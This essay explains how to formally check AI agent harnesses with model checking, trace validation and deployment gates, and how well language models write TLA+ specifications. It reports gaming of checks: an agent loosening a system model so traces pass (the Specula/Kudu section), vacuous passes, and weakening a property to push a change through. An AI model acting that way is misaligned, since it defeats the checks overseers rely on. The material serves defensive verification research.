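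In the second experiment, Max Hirschhorn instead generated tests from the system model. MongoDB's mobile database had to merge conflicting edits the same way on clients and on the server, and the company had just rewritten the server in another programming language. Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating 21 merge rules, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+. One combination of edits crashed TLC because the merge algorithm contained an infinite recursion, which was also in the C++ code. He then limited the system model to three participants, each making one edit to a list of three elements. This gave 4,913 traces, and he turned each into a unit test. The tests covered every branch of the implementation, whereas the handwritten tests had covered 21 percent and millions of fuzzer runs had covered 92 percent.

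Despite this success, test generation is not the better choice for checking code changes. Generated tests show that the program can follow the traces in the system model, but they can easily miss a trace that only the program allows. That mattered less at MongoDB, because merging a given set of edits has one correct result. It matters a great deal for the retry, because tests generated from the old system model of the harness, which contains no timeouts, would never make a command hang.

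Trace validation can find the retry if some test triggers a timeout, as the developer's own unit test does. The log must record either each launch or the value of *fresh*, because TLA+ would otherwise accept the retry as a stuttering step. Validation then fails because the old system model has no move directly from one launch to another.

Maric built a trace validator after the bug returned. His Rust code logs state changes in test builds only, and the tool checks each recorded step separately against the TLA+ specification. Tests can therefore start from a prepared state and leave out what the rest of the blockchain does, but the tool does not establish whether the program could have reached that state. Maric describes the approach as unsound and best-effort, and the checks as slow but just bearable in continuous integration. He had an advantage over the MongoDB server team because he had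 written his models from existing code and they matched it closely. A close match at the start isn't essential, though. Davis reports that engineers on the Confidential Consortium Framework, another large C++ system, worked for months to bring specifications and code into line. They found bugs in the process and achieved the continuous checking that MongoDB had wanted.

### Helwer's argument for controlled execution

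Helwer argued in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (August 2026) that specifications of this kind need a much stronger link to running code. He has worked with TLA+ for years and wrote a guide to building a model checker for it. He says teams used finite-state checkers such as TLC because they gave perhaps 80 percent of the confidence of a formal proof for 20 percent of the effort. Automated theorem proving improved so much in the summer of 2026 that a team may now be able to produce the full proof. That leaves finite-state checkers to test real programs, but Helwer considers both test generation and trace validation too laborious to add to most existing systems.

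The only use Helwer finds compelling is deterministic simulation testing, which runs the whole program under enough control that any run can be repeated exactly. A specification language can describe which actions the program may take and which properties it must satisfy. Helwer believes these descriptions matter only if engineers can also, without modifying the real program's code, steer it reproducibly and return it to a saved state.

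The record supports Helwer on the effort required, since MongoDB spent ten weeks on the server without a result and the Confidential Consortium Framework needed months. But it doesn't support the claim that specifications matter only with controlled execution, because Hirschhorn found the infinite recursion before generating any tests, and Maric's team found the token bug by model checking alone. Helwer also acknowledges that writing a specification helps people think clearly about a design.

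His argument is stronger for code changes. The token bug came back because nothing connected the specification to the next version of the code. Even so, Maric's remedy was ordinary logging during tests, without control over the whole execution. His post does not report that the tool has caught a returning bug, so how well this simpler link works is still uncertain. Controlled execution also has weaknesses. Helwer mentions a Microsoft emulator that made programs run 100 times slower, and notes that the hypervisor-based alternative runs everything on one processor core, so it misses faults that only occur with several cores. Controlled execution is also still a form of testing, so it covers only the runs that someone tries.

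An agent harness should be easier to control than a database cluster, because a test can replace the user, the language model and the shell with scripts and trigger a refusal, a timeout or a crash on demand.

### Rechecking only what changed

Most changes affect a small part of a program, so much of the earlier work may still be valid. With extraction, engineers can reuse the abstraction table and review only the new or altered entries. With direct checking, they can reuse proofs by relying on function contracts. For example, if the launch function calls a function that looks up the user's permissions, the proof of the launch function can use the lookup's contract instead of its code. If a developer rewrites the lookup, the tool has to check the new code against the same contract, but the proof of the launch function remains valid. If the contract changes, the tool has to redo that proof.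 Kolyakov and colleagues found that 725 of the 1,456 function replacements in their sample were verified contracts.

Regression verification compares the old and new versions of a program. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman (2013), whose work on it is cited in Goswami's *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026), set out to prove that similar programs are equivalent. If two versions of a function always return the same output for the same input, results that depend only on that output still hold for the new version, and nobody needs to specify what the function should do.

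For a rule about the order of events, this comparison has to include the events as well as the final output. A launch function with a retry might run the command twice and still return the same final output as the old version, so the tool would have to count each launch as part of the output. It would then report a difference even though the developer meant to change the behaviour. Regression verification is therefore most useful for changes that should not affect behaviour, such as tidying up code. For a new feature, the tool still has to check the property itself.

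A third way to save work is to store each result with a fingerprint of everything it depends on, including the code, contracts, bounds and tool version. The gate can reuse the result as long as the fingerprint stays the same. Maric suggests storing the results of his step checks this way but had not yet done so.

Goswami names regression verification, caching and proof reuse as established techniques but gives no figures for the time they save. The timings that Kolyakov and colleagues collected suggest the savings would be small for most unit proofs. The checker took no more than 0.62 seconds on half of the completed proofs and less than a minute on 97 percent. Amazon's policy of running every proof in a repository is therefore practical. Running all 2,005 proofs once took 25.5 machine hours, or about 46 seconds each, including compilation and measuring code coverage. Reuse would help most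 with the few slow proofs, but these are hard to pick out by size because checking times differed by a factor of up to 10,000 among proofs that covered similar amounts of code.

### How much evidence a change needs

Goswami treats the choice of which old results to reuse for a particular change as an optimisation problem. A coding agent that returns to a program has evidence from earlier work, such as passing tests, type checks and proofs. The properties that the change must preserve are called obligations, and explicit rules specify which pieces of evidence, alone or together, establish each one. An assurance envelope is the set of existing evidence that establishes every obligation using the fewest resources. Sometimes the existing evidence isn't enough to establish them all, so there is no envelope.

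In one of Goswami's examples, two Rust programs, B and C, both compiled and passed local checks on all 30 combinations of state and event. C also passed a check on 781 sequences of up to four events, but B failed it. Both programs have enough evidence for a change that requires only correct local behaviour. B does not have enough for a change that also requires correct sequences, and more local checks would not help. The same applies to the retry, because every function in the harness might satisfy its contract while the launches happen in the wrong order.

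Another example requires evidence both that the software recognises invalid actions and that its verdict controls whether an action goes ahead. Goswami tested a selection method that ignores such combinations and accepts either piece of evidence alone. The method chose insufficient evidence in 135 of 267 synthetic cases. For the approval rule, a team would likewise need evidence both that the approval check gives the right answer and that every launch goes through it.

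Goswami wrote the obligations and rules by hand and did not test whether coding agents work better with an envelope. In several groups of synthetic examples, the envelope contained half of the available evidence or less, but in two groups it needed all of it. These figures count pieces of evidence, so they do not measure how much time or money a team would save. An envelope cannot reveal an obligation that nobody listed. It is useful in a deployment gate because it shows when evidence for a listed obligation is missing, before anyone accepts passing tests as sufficient.

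### A deployment gate, step by step

The methods fit together in a gate with five steps:

1. Find the affected properties. For each property, the gate looks up the code that determines its atomic propositions and whatever that code depends on. The retry changes when "exec" is true, which affects both the approval rule and the return-to-idle rule. If the dependencies are unclear, the gate selects every property.
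2. Update the system model. With extraction, the gate runs the extractor on the new source. With direct checking, it compiles the new source. With a hand-written system model, the developer makes the corresponding edit as part of the same change.
3. Check conformance. With extraction, a person reviews new statements that received a default treatment. With direct checking, the gate confirms that the assumptions still leave some inputs to check and that the proofs reach the changed lines. With a hand-written system model, the gate validates traces from the tests, including at least one that exercises the new code.
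4. Run the model checker on the affected properties, with fixed limits on time and memory.
5. Act on the verdict.

If the team uses a hand-written system model and the developer forgets to add the retry to it, the trace from the timeout test fails validation in step 3. If the developer does add the retry, the trace passes, but in step 4 the model checker returns the counterexample with two launches after one approval. The gate stops the change in both cases. But if the developer forgets to update the model and no test triggers a timeout, both steps pass and the retry goes live. Step 3 therefore has to require a test of the new code.

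After a pass, the gate should release exactly the version it checked and store the bounds and assumptions with the result. After a failure, an engineer replays the counterexample on the real program. If the program can follow it, the change stays blocked. Otherwise, the engineer refines the system model and runs the check again. The developer may also object that the property itself is wrong, for example because one approval was meant to cover all retries. Even if that is true, someone else should approve the new property, since otherwise a developer or a coding agent could get any change through by weakening it.

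Unknown verdicts are uncommon for small proofs. In the study by Kolyakov and colleagues, 54 of the 2,005 proofs exceeded the time or memory limits. One project had disabled 12 proofs in its continuous integration because they were too slow. Its checks still pass without them, so a gate should also treat a missing result as unknown. For the approval rule, the sensible default is to block on unknown, because a second execution may do irreversible damage. If the rest of the release is urgent, the team can ship it without the retry.

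## Which properties are practical to check?

The deployment gate needs a list of properties, and many of the rules that people want AI agents to follow don't belong on it. A property is practical to check before release if it meets four conditions:

- The program's state shows whether each fact in the rule is true.
- The rule depends on only a small part of that state.
- The rule concerns the order of events or access to something.
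- The harness can make the rule hold whatever the language model outputs.

The approval rule meets all four conditions. The property "the agent runs only sensible commands" fails the first, because no variable in the harness records whether a command is sensible.

### Visible facts and small state

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many existing security rules depend on facts that can be checked in advance. Its checker examines an agent's plan, a short Python program that a language model writes before the agent acts. The atomic propositions record which tool the plan calls and whether an argument may come from an untrusted source. The researchers tried to restate 28 policies from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that enforces such rules at run time, and succeeded with 22. The other six depended on facts that the plan does not contain, such as who can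 read a shared file at the moment of the call. The researchers used CTL, a temporal logic about branching futures, but note that a linear logic would have been enough for their examples.

A proposition also has to be tied to the right place in the code. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph of steps from agents built with four common frameworks and checks it against safety rules. For one framework, LangGraph, the tool identifies a human review step by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake a review step called `manager_signoff` for a call to the language model and raise a false alarm. It would presumably also count a step called `human_readable_summary` as a review, which is worse because an agent with no human review could then pass the check.

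The rules themselves usually need little memory. In Agentproof, a monitor for a forbidden event has two states, and one for "b must follow a within k steps" has k + 2. Tracking data is what makes a check require a lot of computation. The approval rule, for example, has a gap because it doesn't record which command the user approved. If the harness only copies commands from place to place, the system model needs just two made-up commands, A and B, to cover this gap, rather than every possible command. Any mix-up will appear as a trace in which the user approves A and the harness runs B.

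### The language model as a source of arbitrary outputs

The system model treats each call to the language model as a free choice, so the model checker explores every next action the harness could receive, including ones no competent language model would give. *Containment Verification* calls this a "havoc oracle" and uses it to prove properties of PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, in the proof language Dafny rather than in temporal logic. *AgentVerify* makes a similar assumption and does use temporal logic (LTL), but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, rates AgentVerify's evidence as at high risk of bias.

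Assuming that the language model can output anything works because the check then covers every trace that the harness can produce with a particular model. If none of the checked traces breaks the rule, the harness follows the rule whichever model it uses. A pass therefore still holds if the weights change or if an attacker hides an instruction in text the agent reads (a prompt injection), because neither can produce an output that the check left out.

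The possible text outputs are unlimited, so the engineer has to group them by what the harness does with them: a request to read a file, a request to run a shell command, text that the harness cannot parse. Unparseable text is easy to forget, and error handling is a likely place for an unguarded path. The grouping must not rely on what a command appears to do. A shell command that begins by listing a directory can go on to contact a server, so a system model that classified commands by their first word would miss the connection. The proposition "the program opens a network connection" should come from the sandbox, the isolated environment in which commands run, or from the function that opens connections.

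Some reasonable rules fail under this assumption. One example is "the agent runs the tests before it commits code". If the harness offers a general shell and the instruction to test first is only in the prompt, the model checker returns a trace in which the language model commits immediately. That counterexample is correct because nothing in the harness prevents the commit. The team can make the rule checkable by having the harness refuse a commit until a test run has succeeded. Otherwise, the team has to accept that the language model might not follow the rule.

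Some of the resulting counterexamples will never happen in practice, and other free choices have the same drawback. Nikolaou and colleagues let every loop in a plan run any number of times and acknowledge that this may block safe plans. Xavier and colleagues treat every branch in a workflow as possible and have not measured how many false alarms result. This drawback is usually acceptable for a permission layer, because the layer has to hold when the language model misbehaves.

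The alternative would be to include the neural network itself in the system model. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) studied agents controlled by simple feed-forward networks in environments that can respond in more than one way. They proved that even reachability, whether such a system can ever enter a given state, is undecidable. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, but their upper bound on its complexity is still exponential or worse. Language models are vastly larger than the networks they studied.

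### Common patterns

Most practical rules take one of a few forms. In this table, *act* means that a tool call starts, *net* means that the program opens a network connection, and *box* means that the program is inside the sandbox.

| Pattern | Rule for an agent harness | LTL formula | As an invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | No network call outside the sandbox | G ¬(net ∧ ¬box) | Already an invariant |
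| Precedence | A log entry before the first action | ¬act W log | G(act → logged) |
| Permanence | After a stop signal, no further action | G(stop → G ¬act) | G(act → ¬stopped) |
| Response | Every request gets an answer | G(request → F answer) | None, because this is a liveness property |

The extra variables *logged* and *stopped* start false. *logged* becomes permanently true at the first log entry, and *stopped* does so at the first stop signal. Small differences in how the propositions are defined matter. For example, if *act* meant "a tool call is in progress", a stop signal that arrived during a tool call would violate the permanence rule immediately, before the harness could react.

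In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett tested whether a handful of patterns covers most specifications. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and students on a graduate course. The systems ranged from communication protocols and avionics to databases. Of these specifications, 511 (92 percent) fitted one of eight patterns. Response was the most common, with 245, followed by universality (a condition that always holds) with 119, absence with 85 and precedence with 26. Most specifications applied to the whole run rather than a part of it, such as the time between two events.

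The 92 percent match rate is somewhat inflated. The three researchers, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the specifications, and 49 of the matches were to variants of the response pattern that the researchers added after finding them in the survey. Still, response, universality and absence were also the three most common patterns, in the same order, among the 251 specifications written by outsiders. The survey covers only the properties people chose to write down, which may not be the ones their systems most needed, and it long predates AI agents.

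For agents, Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their policies fitted a language with seven forms, but they wrote both the policies and the language. A rule can also fit a pattern and still be wrong. Their policy "deploy -> F approve" is meant to ensure that deployments have approval, but under their definition it only requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. The first deployment can therefore go ahead without approval. They presumably intended a precedence rule.

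Dwyer and colleagues warn that precedence does not pair each later event with its own earlier one, so a single log entry permits any number of actions. The first version of the approval rule had the same flaw, and the same fix works here.

LTL formulas that count events are hard to read. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of requiring that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between a call and the opening of its doors, which takes five nested "until" operators. A limit of three retries after one approval has the same form, so an engineer would do better to add a counter and check the invariant retries ≤ 3.

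### Why liveness rules are rarer in practice

Response was the most common pattern in the 1999 survey, but 99.1 percent of the invariants that Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) generated for 48 systems with their tool *Specula* were safety properties. The two figures suggest that liveness rules become less attractive as the program being checked gets closer to real code. They don't show a trend over time, because the survey covered any rule that people had written for a verification tool, often for small hand-made system models, while Specula works from large bodies of system code.

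Liveness rules are difficult to check partly because they usually depend on how the user or the model behaves. The return-to-idle rule fails if the user never answers, and "the agent eventually finishes the task" fails if an arbitrary language model requests file listings forever. Neither is a bug in the harness. The team has to exclude these cases with fairness assumptions, which can also hide real faults, such as the endless retry.

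Incomplete searches are also less useful for liveness. Random exploration of a huge state space can find a safety violation by chance, but to find a liveness violation the search has to return to a state it has already visited. Cheng and colleagues therefore check liveness formulas directly only when the tool can explore every state. Otherwise, they look for deadlocks, which are states from which the system cannot move.

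A rule with a step limit, such as "within 20 steps, the harness answers or reports a timeout", is usually closer to what teams want than an "eventually" with no limit, and the limit makes it a safety property.

Liveness is easier to check for a single plan that is sure to end. Dantas and colleagues define the properties of such plans over finite traces, where "eventually" means "before the plan ends", so each property is either met or violated by the last step. One CaMeLoT rule requires an agent handling security alerts to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. When a user's request led a language model to write a plan that left the ticket open for the day shift, the tool rejected the plan before it ran.

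### What plain LTL cannot state

An LTL formula is checked against one trace at a time, and only the order of states in that trace matters. Detecting an information leak requires comparing traces. Suppose the harness holds a secret key and writes "retrying" to a public log only if the key starts with a letter. Either log looks harmless alone, but the difference between them reveals whether the key starts with a letter. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) describes the corresponding requirement, noninterference, under which all runs whose inputs differ only in the secret must look the same to an observer.

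Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which can refer to several traces in one formula. With π and π′ standing for any two traces, *in* for all inputs except the key, and *out* for the log, the rule is

∀π ∀π′: G(in_π = in_π′) → G(out_π = out_π′)

Standard algorithms can verify some hyperproperties, including noninterference, according to *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021). The usual method is to run two copies of the program side by side and compare their outputs, which can square the number of states. Finkbeiner notes in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) that HyperLTL and logics of knowledge can each express properties that the other cannot.

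Once the key is in an agent's language model prompt, any later output may reveal it, so noninterference fails unless the harness keeps those outputs from the observer. The team can often replace noninterference with a simpler requirement, that the prompt-building function never receives the key. This absence rule is stricter than necessary, since an agent might use the key safely, but plain LTL can state it and a model checker can decide it.

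LTL can be used to check whether a trace with an unapproved email exists, but not whether "the chance of an unapproved email is below one in a thousand". Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express that property as P<0.001[F unapproved]. The system model then needs a probability for every step, so the check can no longer leave out the language model. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a chain of random steps and checks a bounded part of it. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) turns each state of a task into a prompt, asks the language model for an action, and builds up the states that its choices can reach. These methods can answer questions about likely behaviour that cannot be answered by assuming arbitrary output, but their results apply only to one set of weights and one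 way of writing the prompt, so the work must be repeated for a new language model.

Real-time deadlines need metric temporal logic (MTL), which attaches a time interval to each operator. For example, "every pending request ends within 30 seconds" becomes G(pending → F[0,30] idle). LTL and the "within k steps" rules in Agentproof can count steps, but one step may last a millisecond or an hour. Checking the MTL rule requires a system model with clocks and limits on how long each step can take, and nobody can guarantee such a limit for a remote server. It is usually more practical to put a timer in the harness and use LTL to check that no command starts after the timer expires.

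LTL also cannot express that something remains possible. "The harness can always get back to idle" is AG EF idle in CTL, meaning that from every reachable state some path leads to idle. The harness with the retry satisfies the CTL property because it can leave the running state at any time, but it violates the LTL rule that it must eventually return to idle.

### Why "the agent does not deceive" has no usable proposition

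An engineer checking this rule would need a proposition such as "this message is deceptive". Whether a message is deceptive depends on its meaning, the facts, the reader's existing beliefs and perhaps the language model's goal. The harness stores the message as a string of characters and has no variable for any of these. Xavier and colleagues therefore leave the truthfulness of outputs outside their tool's scope.

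A team could add a classifier, a second language model that reads each message and sets *flagged* to true or false. The rule G(send → ¬flagged) is then easy to check. A pass shows that the harness never sends a message that the classifier has flagged, but the harness could still send deceptive messages that the classifier misses.

The team also cannot simply combine the pass with the classifier's error rate. If the classifier misses 1 percent of deceptive messages and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred deceptive messages gets through is about 63 percent. The error rate is also an average over a set of test messages, while the arbitrary-output assumption covers the worst message the language model could write. If there is a deceptive message that the classifier misses, the language model may send it.

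Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) show in *Bounded Loops* that an error rate may mean little outside the test set. They studied automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work, written as ordinary scripts with no classifier or temporal logic. To measure the false-accept rate, they damaged correct work in known ways and counted how often the checks still passed it. After they used these tests to repair the checks, the checks passed none of 209 damaged examples. They then froze the checks and introduced new kinds of damage, and the false-accept rate rose to 23.3 percent.

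They also describe "self-attestation", where the party under scrutiny supplies the value the check relies on. A classifier has this fault if it judges a command by the language model's own explanation of it. Classifiers can still be useful as an additional barrier. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring a language model's approval on top of a fixed check never lets more bad work through, though it may block more good work.

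The team can also replace the broad rule with a narrower one about facts that the harness records. For example, if the harness, rather than the language model, writes the status line "tests passed", the team can check G(shows_passed → tests_succeeded), taking tests_succeeded from the test program's exit code. This prevents a false status line, but the language model can still make the same false claim in its own prose.

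### Passing because nothing happens

A property can also hold for a reason that makes the result worthless. Suppose a developer reorganises the launch code and introduces a condition that is never true. After an approval, the harness now goes straight back to idle. It can never reach the running state, so *exec* is never true, and the approval rule holds:

(¬exec W appr) ∧ G(exec → X(¬exec W appr))

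The model checker searches five combined states of the harness and monitor and finds no violation. The return-to-idle rule passes too, so neither check reveals that the agent can no longer run any command.

This is a vacuous pass. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the usual definition, under which a formula holds vacuously if we can replace some part of it with anything without changing the result. The paper also gives an older name, "antecedent failure", for the case where the "if" part of a rule is never true.

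The tool detects this problem by replacing *appr* with "false", the value that makes the rule hardest to satisfy. "No execution until false" means no execution ever, so the formula simplifies to G ¬exec. In the original harness this stronger formula fails, with the counterexample idle, pending, approved, running. Failure is the desired result here, because the trace shows a launch that the rule permits only because of the approval. In the reorganised harness the stronger formula passes, which means that approvals don't affect the result, so the tool reports a vacuous pass.

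Checking for vacuity adds modest work. *LASA* (2025), which concerns security properties for computer chips, restates a theorem that checking a formula for vacuity takes at most about as long as running one ordinary check for each part of the formula. A team without a vacuity tool can get most of the benefit by running the model checker on G ¬exec and treating a pass as a warning.

In this example, users would soon notice that the agent had stopped working. A more dangerous change moves the launch code to a new function while *exec* still refers to the old one. Commands then run without approval, but the rule passes because *exec* is never true in the system model. The vacuity check gives the same warning in both cases, so someone has to look at the code to see which has occurred.

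Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks, in code that had passed review and shipped. In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. They fixed this by also requiring that the original transactions still exist, which serves the same purpose as requiring a trace that reaches *exec*.

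A vacuous pass can be correct. A harness in read-only mode should never reach *exec*, and an absence rule such as "no network call outside the sandbox" passes because the event never happens. A vacuity check can also miss a real error. If the harness has two ways to launch a command and only one of them still sets *exec*, the tool finds an approved launch through that one and does not flag the other.

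## Can language models write the properties and the system models?

A deployment gate needs properties and often a hand-written system model, and for large programs only experts could write them. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one system model takes months to years to write. Cheng and colleagues, who developed Specula, had earlier written TLA+ specifications of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs, and of the operating system Asterinas. Each specification, meaning a system model together with its invariants, took months, which limited the work to a few projects. Language models can now produce a specification in hours, but a wrong one may be worse than none if a gate relies on it.

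### Where language models fail on their own

The SysMoBench benchmark tests how well language models write TLA+ system models of existing code. It contains eleven systems, from locks of about 200 lines to ZooKeeper's leader election, which has 5,360 lines. It automatically checks whether the TLA+ is valid, whether TLC can run it, whether it conforms to traces recorded from the real system, and whether it satisfies invariants that the researchers supply.

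In 2025, four language models wrote good system models of a simple lock but much worse ones of Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps a log identical on several machines. From a direct prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced valid TLA+ for Raft, and fewer than 8 percent of the code's logged actions conformed to it. When an agent using Sonnet instead translated the code statement by statement, conformance rose to 15 percent. That system model satisfied 92 percent of the invariants, so a team that looked only at the model checker's results would have thought it nearly perfect.

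The language models also had a lot of help. An engineer who uses TLA+ points out in a review of the benchmark, also titled *SysMoBench*, that the direct prompt listed which actions to include and which to leave out. The engineer thinks making those choices is most of the work of modeling a system.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, published in May 2026, reports tests of newer language models by the benchmark's developers. Syntax scores were close to 100 percent, but the leading language models averaged only about 46 percent on conformance and 41 percent on invariants. They often scored low because they reproduced textbook designs instead of describing the code. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server keeps one vote from each of its peers, and a new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet's system model kept both, as many textbook specifications do, and so reached states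 that the real program cannot reach. When a real server receives a message from a newer election round, it updates its own round number and then processes the message. The system model rejected these messages, so it left out states that occur in every election.

In a deployment gate, leaving real behaviour out of the system model is the more dangerous mistake because it can hide a violation. A language model that has seen many permission systems might write down the usual cycle from request to approval to execution and omit the retry. The approval rule would then pass even if the retry violates it.

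In the 2025 tests, the generated system models violated 8.3 percent of the safety invariants. They violated 41.9 percent of the liveness properties, partly because fairness assumptions were missing or wrong.

### How Specula works

Specula, which Cheng and colleagues described in July 2026, guides a coding agent through the whole process without human help. The agent is Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 by default. Specula checks mainly TLA+ invariants, in five steps:

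1. Infer the invariants. The agent reads the code, documentation, tests, bug reports and revision history, and has to cite evidence for each invariant.
2. Write the system model in TLA+, keeping only the details that some invariant depends on.
3. Validate traces. The agent adds logging to the real program, runs it, and repairs the system model or the logging until the system model allows the recorded traces.
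4. Run TLC, first on all traces up to a certain depth and then on long random ones.
5. Replay each violation in the real program.

The evidence from the first step helps the agent notice where a program deliberately departs from the standard algorithm. Under Raft's usual rule, an entry counts as committed only when most servers have it in durable storage. MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed once most servers have it in memory, because this is faster. The agent found this decision in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant, that no server reports an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log.

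In the second step, the agent also derives smaller system models for particular scenarios to limit state explosion. For instance, a smaller model might leave out crashes or treat a whole election as a single step.

To replay a violation, the agent writes a test that forces events to occur in the counterexample's order, mainly by calling the program's public functions and inserting delays. Under Specula's rules, the agent may not put the program directly into an illegal state, call private functions or change the program's logic. In the runs that Cheng and colleagues recorded, 47.5 percent of the violations that reached this step were real bugs. The agent dismissed another 48.8 percent, using evidence from the program to correct the system model or the invariants. A gate that blocked a change whenever the model checker found a violation, without replaying it, would therefore raise about one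 false alarm for every real bug.

### Why Specula pairs trace validation with model checking

Reward hacking means achieving a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. An agent that only has to make trace validation pass can do this by removing conditions from the system model until the model allows almost any behavior. For example, to make a recorded trace fit the model of the data store Kudu, an agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived, when it should have allowed this only where entries conflict. The faulty model passed trace validation, but the model checker found that a delayed message could delete a committed entry.

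Conversely, model checking alone can be cheated with a system model that never launches a command and so passes vacuously. Trace validation rejects such a system model because the recorded traces contain launches.

Using both checks makes it hard for the agent to succeed by loosening or tightening the system model. Both checks together still depend on the right invariants and on traces that exercise the relevant code. If a repaired system model violates an invariant, the agent may also revise the invariant, provided it cites evidence that the invariant is wrong. Specula revised invariants for 36 of the 48 systems it checked.

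### What Specula found

The 48 systems were open-source distributed and concurrent programs, none of them AI software. Cheng and colleagues report 249 bugs, 42 of them already known but unfixed. Model checking revealed 200, and the agent noticed the other 49 while reading the code and writing the system models. The median counterexample had nine steps. Checking a system took a median of 3.69 hours and cost a median of $57. By the time of the paper, the researchers had reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

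Cheng and colleagues say that Specula reports no false positives because it reproduces the violations in the real code. That is good evidence that the behaviour can occur, whatever mistakes the language model made earlier. It doesn't show that developers will regard the behaviour as a bug, and 160 of the bugs had not been reported to them. A gate also has to rely on passes, and there is no comparable evidence behind those. The researchers acknowledge that the agent may leave something out of the system model or miss an invariant, and so fail to detect a bug.

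The researchers compared Specula on five of the systems with two simpler set-ups that used the same prompts. They also tried Specula with weaker language models. The last column gives each set-up's overall SysMoBench score on these systems.

| Set-up | Bugs found | SysMoBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Specula, Opus 4.8 | 62 | 100% |
| Claude Code with official TLA+ tools, Opus 4.8 | 3 | 82% |
| Claude Code alone, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 81% |
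| Specula, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 93% |
| Specula, Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 47% |

The simpler set-ups wrote fairly good system models but found almost no bugs. According to the researchers, they often left out the behaviour that mattered and checked fewer invariants. An average check on MongoDB also cost only $3.82 with Claude Code alone, compared with $47.54 with Specula, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to Specula's design and how much to its larger budget. But a large budget was not enough by itself. Specula cost 61 percent as much with Sonnet 4.6 as with Opus 4.8 and found a sixth of the bugs.

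### Checking a GCC patch before the merge

In one case, Specula checked a proposed change to libgomp, a library that helps programs divide work among threads and is part of the widely used compiler GCC. Threads in such a program regularly meet at a barrier, where each waits until the others arrive. The unmerged patch added a faster barrier, and the developers asked for help checking it.

This was probably the "flat" barrier that Malcomson (2025) proposed in *Implement "flat" barrier in libgomp*, since the Specula paper acknowledges Malcomson's feedback. According to the proposal, on some workloads with 72 or 144 cores, starting parallel work took much longer with libgomp than with the equivalent library from the LLVM compiler project.

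Cheng and colleagues told the agent to concentrate on the patch. The agent found two bugs in a run that took about six hours of computing time, and people spent another hour and a half confirming the results.

The patch had introduced one of them. The barrier stores its round number and several status flags in a single integer. One flag marks a pending cancellation, which means the threads should stop. When the barrier moved to the next round, a function recalculated the integer from the round number, which erased all the flags, and then restored only one, which was not the cancellation flag. If a cancellation was under way at that moment, some threads stopped while the others carried on as if the round had ended normally.

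Specula had inferred the rule that a cancellation flag must survive the move to the next round. If *cancelled* means that the flag is set and *advance* means that the next step starts a new round, we could write this in LTL as

G((cancelled ∧ advance) → X cancelled)

Specula checked it as a TLA+ invariant. The patch's developer confirmed the bug and fixed it.

The other bug was a deadlock that had been in the existing barrier since 2021. One of the two ways to wake a thread waiting at the barrier failed to mark that work was pending, so a thread could wake up, find nothing to do and go back to sleep with work still in the queue. This happened only if an outside thread finished its task after all the others had begun to wait. The agent made the deadlock happen every time by inserting a delay in the outside thread, and the same developer confirmed the bug. The violated rule, that every wake-up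 at the barrier must set the "pending" flag, is a safety property because a single wake-up without the flag violates it, although Cheng and colleagues call it a liveness invariant.

A gate should block the patch until the developer fixes the cancellation bug. Blocking it over the deadlock would not help, because the deadlock exists with or without the patch. The gate can tell the two kinds of bug apart by replaying each counterexample on the old version, where the code allows it. Six hours is reasonable for a risky change to a barrier, but too long for every small edit. The developers had also asked for the check and could judge the results, which won't be true of every team.

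### From English sentences to LTL

Another way to get properties is to have a language model translate rules from English into LTL. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) reports that existing systems translated the structure of sentences accurately but struggled with grounding, which means connecting the words of a rule to the propositions of a particular system. A grounding mistake could cause the check to miss violations of the approval rule even if the formula looked right. For example, if the language model took "approved" to mean that the harness had shown the request to the user, a harness that launched commands without waiting for an answer would pass.

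*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested GPT-4o with five examples in the prompt. The model wrote syntactically valid LTL 78.2 percent of the time, but only 14.7 percent of its formulas had the right meaning, compared with 27.8 percent for the paper's specialised system. The main fault was that language models used propositions that didn't match the ones they were given. Newer language models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Dantas and colleagues also found valid formulas with the wrong meaning across the studies they reviewed, and warn that verification built on such translations may give false assurance.

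A short sentence can be hard to translate into temporal logic. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formulas became larger, their temporal operators more deeply nested, and their automata bigger. The length of the English text was a less consistent predictor. The formula for the six-word sentence "Each execution needs a fresh approval" has four temporal operators.

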